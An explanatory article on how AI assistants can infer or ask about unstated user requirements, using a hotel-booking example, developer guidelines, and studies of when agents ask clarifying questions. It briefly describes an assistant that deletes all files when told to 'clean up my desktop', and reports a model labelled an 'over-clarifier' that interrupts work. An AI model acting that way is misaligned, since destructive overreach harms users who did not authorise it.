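Zheng and colleagues suggest three remedies but didn't test them. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the recommendation rest on assumptions. For the hotel, it might write "142 euros a night, under your limit" and "cot not confirmed". A general label such as "budget covered" could make things worse by leading the user to think nothing was left to check.

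An assistant could also check its own work more thoroughly wherever it has asked a question, because people are most likely to miss mistakes there. This seems the most promising remedy because it takes no effort from the user. But it helps only with requirements the assistant knows about, so it can't catch a missing cot if nobody has mentioned a child.

The third remedy is to make people stop and think, for example by asking them to compare the plan with their requirements before they accept it. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar interruptions reduced people's reliance on bad AI advice, although people liked them less. If the assistant did this for every hotel, travellers would soon click through without reading. Asking makes more sense just before a non-refundable payment.

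For drafts, the simplest precaution is to state the guess first, as in "I've assumed one adult travelling for work".

### What do developers tell their models to do?

The companies that make assistants give them general advice on unstated goals, but no thresholds. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, lists three things Claude should look for when someone makes a request. *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too freely. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. *Final goals* are the reasons for the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it finds. *Background desiderata* are standards that people take for granted, such as keeping a program in the language it's already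 written in.

Anthropic notes that people might not mention these background standards even if asked about their goals, so a general question might not bring them up. Anthropic wants Claude to choose the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) focuses more on what the assistant is about to do. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

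OpenAI's wording fits the Lisbon request better. Nothing in the request suggests that it leaves out a toddler, but an assistant that considers what its booking depends on is more likely to notice that it has assumed one adult. Both companies leave the assistant to judge how likely and how serious a mistake would be, and both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

Gulati and colleagues also measured how often agents ask when they can. They gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks, with a simulated user ready to supply the missing information:

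| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the sessions. Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier", but asking that often isn't obviously too much, since every task had something missing. The timing is a clearer problem, because the two models that asked questions had, on average, done nearly half of the work before the first one. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 despite asking less, but that may be because it was better at the tasks.

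These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In ordinary use, agents also get many requests they can carry out without asking anything, so they may stop to ask much less often than they did in these tests.

### Could the assistant remember instead?

An assistant that booked last summer's trip may already know about the toddler. Horvitz's principles include remembering recent interactions and learning from what the user does. LookOut, for example, recorded whether people opened their calendar after reading an email and used this to improve its guesses. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user's history can override some of the assistant's defaults without the user saying anything.

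When an assistant remembers a traveller's preferences, the traveller doesn't need to write or answer anything. This suits preferences that seldom change, since someone who couldn't sleep above a bar last year probably can't this year either. Remembering also helps people who leave things out because they think the assistant already knows.

Memory is less reliable for facts that change from trip to trip. Suppose the assistant remembers a family holiday and becomes 95% sure that this is another one, when the true chance is only 70%. It will value a question at 0.4 when the question is worth 2.4, and may book a family room for a business trip without asking. It is safer to use the memory to ask a better question, such as "Will your two-year-old be coming again?", which the traveller can answer in one word.

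The other drawback is privacy. To learn from its users, LookOut had to store their emails, and a hotel assistant would have to keep notes about a child, someone's sleep and how much they can afford. Anyone who shares the account could see these notes, a security breach could expose them, and the assistant might mention the budget in front of a colleague. Users also reveal this information when they answer a question, but the assistant can forget the answer once the trip is over.

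The benefit of remembering something depends on how often it will save a question, whereas the risk lasts for as long as the assistant keeps it. A preference for quiet rooms may be worth storing for someone who travels every week, but for someone who books one holiday a year, storing it for a year saves only a few seconds of typing. The traveller's budget is more sensitive and more likely to change, so the assistant would usually do better to ask about it each time. The traveller should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored, partly for privacy and partly because details go out of date, such as a two-year-old's need for a cot.
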